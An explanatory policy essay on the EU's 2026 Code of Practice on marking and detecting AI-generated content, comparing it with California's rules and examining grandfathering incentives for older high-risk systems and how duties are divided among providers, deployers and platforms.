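The European Commission published its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* in June 2026, after six independent experts led the drafting. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission describes the Code as a way to comply with the AI Act that adds no new obligations. Regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, so a company that signs knows in advance what they will check.

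Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish in the Code between what signatories "will" do, which is mandatory for them, and what they are merely "encouraged" to do. The main mandatory measures for providers are as follows:

1. Mark images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs in two ways, with signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither.
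2. Keep any metadata marks already in a file when somebody uses it as input. If a user asks an AI tool to change the background of a marked picture, the new picture should keep the existing record.
3. Forbid deployers and others, in the terms of use or documentation, to remove or tamper with metadata marks on purpose.
4. Don't sell or promote tools for getting around the marks.
5. Provide a free detector, though smaller providers may charge heavy users.
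6. Make watermark detection work across providers by 2 February 2027.

IPTC (2026) notes that C2PA is the only technology that meets the Code's description of signed metadata, although the Code doesn't name C2PA. Providers that choose C2PA can therefore use one format to satisfy both the EU and California.

The sixth measure could save fact-checkers a lot of work, because they currently have to upload a suspicious picture to each company's detector in turn. Providers can solve this by building a shared detector, by adopting a standard way to send a file to the right detector, or by adding a public "signpost" to the content that shows which detector to use. A signpost only helps while it remains in the file, so a shared detector would be better for altered pictures.

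The Code also requires providers to keep old marks readable. A provider that replaces its detector must make sure the new one can read the old marks. If it closes down without replacing the detector, it must give the detector to the authorities. Otherwise, no one could identify the pictures it had marked once its servers went offline.

The ban on removing marks is much weaker. Signatories must include it in their terms or documentation, but they aren't responsible if others ignore it, and the Code sets no deadline for acting against those who do. The ban also covers only metadata, though a determined person might also remove the watermark. For open-source models, the provider only has to mention the practice in the documentation, because a binding ban could conflict with the freedom to modify that their licences grant.

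Another weakness is that providers largely judge their own compliance. Their marks should survive screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing and translation, but only as far as this is technically feasible. Anthropic already expects translation to defeat its text watermark. The Code doesn't specify how often a mark has to survive, and each company can use its own tests until experts agree on standard ones.

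Contract terms alone may not satisfy another part of the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that can foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, unless their providers have taken adequate precautions. William Fry concludes that a provider relying only on contract terms would struggle to show that its precautions were adequate. That standard is sensible, because terms of use restrain only people who read them and fear the consequences of breaking them.

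### Older high-risk systems

Every generator eventually has to comply with the marking rule, but the EU sets separate duties for high-risk systems, which include those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at school. Their providers will have to document them, have them assessed and build in human oversight. Mondaq's *Yes, August 2 Still Matters* (2026) explains that the EU postponed these duties because national authorities and technical standards weren't ready. Most now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

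Under Article 111 of the Act, many high-risk systems in use before the duties begin have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. This spares operators a sudden bill for systems they bought under different rules, and it spares regulators from reviewing thousands of old systems at once. But it can also give companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged.

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that screens job applications. A redesign would make the tool reject fewer good candidates. It would cost €40,000 and bring in €100,000 of extra sales, so without the rule the vendor would gain €60,000. If the redesign counts as a significant change and compliance costs €150,000, the vendor would lose €90,000, so it would not make the change.

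If every system had to comply by a fixed date, the vendor would owe the €150,000 whether or not it redesigned the tool. The redesign would still be worth an extra €60,000, so the vendor would have a reason to do it. However, a vendor that expected to earn only €50,000 more from the old tool would probably withdraw it, even counting the gain from a redesign. Its customers would then have to find a replacement, perhaps at short notice.

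The rule may also discourage vendors from replacing a product's old model with a newer one that has better safeguards, because the replacement could well count as a significant change. A vendor that rents its model will have to replace it when the developer retires it, which could bring the product under the Act, while a vendor that downloads an open-weight model can keep the same version indefinitely. The rule could therefore give vendors a reason to choose open-weight models, which the developer cannot update once they have been downloaded.

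The EU could reduce these problems without making everyone comply at once. It could publish a list of safety improvements that don't count as significant changes, such as adding a filter or an approval step. It could also set a distant deadline for systems to comply whether or not their design has changed. The Act as adopted in 2024 set such a deadline, August 2030, for systems intended for public authorities.

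### Who should have the duty?

California and the EU both divide responsibility among several parties, and each choice has a different weakness.

| Party | Why give it the duty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | It can mark everything its system makes, and there are relatively few large providers | It has little control over copies of the model |
| Deployer | It knows how it uses the content and whether the result could deceive people | There are many deployers, and regulators can inspect only a few |
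| Platform | It handles the file just before the public sees it | It can preserve only the marks that reach it |

Suppose providers mark 90% of AI-generated pictures and platforms correctly label 60% of the marked ones. Viewers then see a label on 54% of AI-generated pictures. Having providers mark every picture would raise that figure only to 60%, while having platforms correctly label 90% of marked pictures would raise it to 81%. At rates like these, it is better to put more pressure on platforms than on providers.

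The EU's Code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata, which is a serious weakness. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) finds it unclear who would be liable if somebody stripped the marks from a deepfake and spread it online. The provider could argue that its marks met the required standard, and the platform could argue that it received an unmarked file. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, but it is unclear what they must do about deepfakes. California's ban on stripping is clearer, and the EU would do well to copy it.

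Cost is a reasonable objection to covering small providers, which would probably spend far more on running a detector, testing it and paying lawyers than on adding the marks. California reduces this cost by letting providers use another organisation's tool, and the EU's Code lets them rely on marks and detectors from the model's developer. If the developer offers neither, a small provider has to find or build its own.

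Open-weight models are the hardest case. The first draft of the EU's Code would have imposed firm obligations on model developers that signed it, even those that don't sell a finished product. Slaughter and May notes that the final version only encourages them to build in marks, since Article 50 applies to finished systems. WITNESS (2026) had asked for stronger requirements for open-weight models. If one developer builds a watermark into a popular model, thousands of app makers can use the watermark without building their own.

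A developer can't guarantee that a mark will survive in a model that anyone can alter. If the law made developers liable for every altered copy, they might stop publishing models, and people who use them for research or private work would lose access. A fairer rule would require developers to release image, audio and video models with marking switched on and a working detector, but not hold them liable when somebody else removes the marks. Honest app makers would then have to do extra work to leave the marks out rather than to put them in, though the rule wouldn't stop people who want to deceive others.
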